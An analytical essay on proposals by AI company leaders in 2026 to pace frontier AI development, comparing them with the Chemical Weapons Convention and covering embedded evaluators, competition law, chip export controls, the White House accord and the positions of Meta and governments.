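In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according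 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about accidents inside a company.

The evaluators would be at the AI companies all the time, whereas an OPCW team leaves a Schedule 2 plant within 96 hours. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Small chemical firms worried about inspectors for the same reason.

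Amodei's second step raises a legal problem, because competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may break competition law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The legal risk gives companies that want to slow down another reason to favour a law or a treaty over a private deal.

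On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed such initiatives, but two months later he warned that a single company that broke ranks could endanger everyone, Stanton reports.

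He made that argument in a 30 November essay that set out five principles for American legislation, covering risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and limits on the industry's overall pace. His proposal would let the government block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk was unacceptable, whereas chemical companies never had to give the OPCW power to stop a legitimate product.

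The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. But it did not propose a specific cap or say who should enforce one.

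Two of the leading developers have therefore asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. They may want to write those rules before somebody else does, as the chemical industry did. Democrats, who have promised comprehensive AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

Critics see a more selfish motive. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei's rules would let established companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar complaint about large chemical companies in 1997. Some of Amodei's other positions count against this reading. He wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for a single national law and immunity from lawsuits. A waiting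 period could still help a company that had already built a strong model.

### Meta's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. He argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because users will avoid AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking other companies to wait. Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators and said other companies could follow Meta in giving most of their computing power to products rather than to a race towards self-improving AI.

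His argument is strongest when an agent harms the company's own customers, who can leave. It is weaker when an agent attacks somebody who never chose to use it, or when the damage is greater than the company could pay. Still, Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone, although Anthropic and OpenAI describe doing so as very costly.

Companies that are behind also have different interests from the leaders. They could use a limit on only the most capable models to catch up, but a limit that slowed everybody equally could keep them behind. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta had caught up with the leading developers, and argued that this ended any hope of controlling their pace. That goes too far, because a law could bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, but a voluntary agreement would be much weaker without Meta.

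### Chips as a reason to join

The Convention puts commercial pressure on countries outside it by restricting their trade in listed chemicals. An AI treaty could restrict non-members' access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, or cloud services. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. The OPCW helps its members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, and Wasil and colleagues think an AI agreement could similarly attract governments by sharing safe applications.

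These inducements would depend on a few supplier countries. Of the three companies that made the most advanced chips in 2023, TSMC is Taiwanese, Samsung is South Korean and Intel is American. All three rely on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced machines that print circuits onto silicon. If these countries restricted sales together, a country outside the treaty would find it very hard to replace what they supplied, but the restriction could largely fail if one of them kept selling.

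Taiwan would need a special arrangement in an AI treaty. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty that copied the Convention's ban on trade with non-members might cut its members off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Chips also keep working for years after delivery, whereas an ink factory needs regular supplies of thiodiglycol. A country that expected sanctions could buy chips in advance. A cloud company could cut off a customer much faster, but that would not affect a country with its own data centres.

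Amodei wants to use the same suppliers for a different purpose, which is to preserve the American lead. He has asked American lawmakers to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to end Chinese remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that keeping the lead would give American companies room to be careful. But the controls would give China no reason to join a treaty if it still could not buy chips after accepting inspections. A country could escape the Convention's trade limits by joining. An American offer to relax the controls in return for inspections would create a similar incentive, though it could also help China catch up.

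Market access would give American AI companies less reason to support a treaty than it gave chemical firms in 1997. The chemical firms stood to lose sales because the Convention was about to take effect without the United States. If countries formed an AI treaty without the United States, they would have trouble threatening American companies in the same way, because the United States is home to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and to the largest cloud providers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory threaten to withhold supplies, but they depend on American technology and military support and would be very unlikely to try.

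### Governments that want to win

When the Senate voted on the Convention, the United States had already decided to give up its chemical weapons, so the Pentagon lost little that it still wanted. Governments today, however, want better AI for their armies and economies.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei supports blocking chip exports, which makes the accusation easier to believe in Beijing. He also considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first.

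Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause together, a developer elsewhere might still catch up in a couple of years unless they enforced the agreement worldwide. These are rough guesses, but they explain why a president might refuse to slow down alone even if he accepted the companies' warnings.

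The new Congress could pass stricter domestic rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects the Trump administration to veto them, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Even with that majority, Congress could not negotiate a treaty in the president's place. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not limit what either country builds.

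In 1991, chemical industry associations also asked for broader inspections than governments would accept. But those governments were already negotiating a ban and disagreed mainly about how to verify compliance. AI companies that want a treaty would first have to persuade their governments to negotiate one.

### Who speaks for the industry

The chemical associations that pledged at Canberra in 1989 to work for a ban represented most of the world's large producers, so governments could be fairly confident that the industry would cooperate.

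No AI association has comparable authority. Some Meta employees signed the July letter, but their chief executive argued against a coordinated slowdown less than two months later. The companies Axios named were all American, so the letter gave governments little idea of what Chinese developers would accept. AI companies also disagree about whether developers should publish model weights for anyone to download. A separate open letter in July defended the practice, and Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Anthropic published its own position three days later. In it, Amodei warned of misuse but denied that the company had ever advocated a ban.

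A treaty might not need a trade association if it only had to bind a handful of companies. In September, Alberto thought that two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Officials could meet the heads of all the leading developers in one room. Evaluators could work permanently inside five companies, whereas the OPCW has to divide about 200 visits a year among roughly 5,000 sites.

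Companies are more likely to all keep a promise when there are fewer of them. If each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is 81 per cent for two companies, 59 per cent for five and 12 per cent for 20. In practice, their decisions would affect one another, because companies would be more willing to comply if they could see others complying, and quicker to stop if one was cheating.

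The small number of leading AI developers is the best reason to think that an AI agreement could be easier than the Convention. But it also means that each company that stays out matters more. A small chemical firm that ignored the Canberra pledge could not have undone it, whereas one leading AI developer outside an agreement could put pressure on all the others to speed up. The group may also grow. Within a month of Alberto's judgement that the leaders would be hard to catch, Fortune reported that Meta had reached the frontier.
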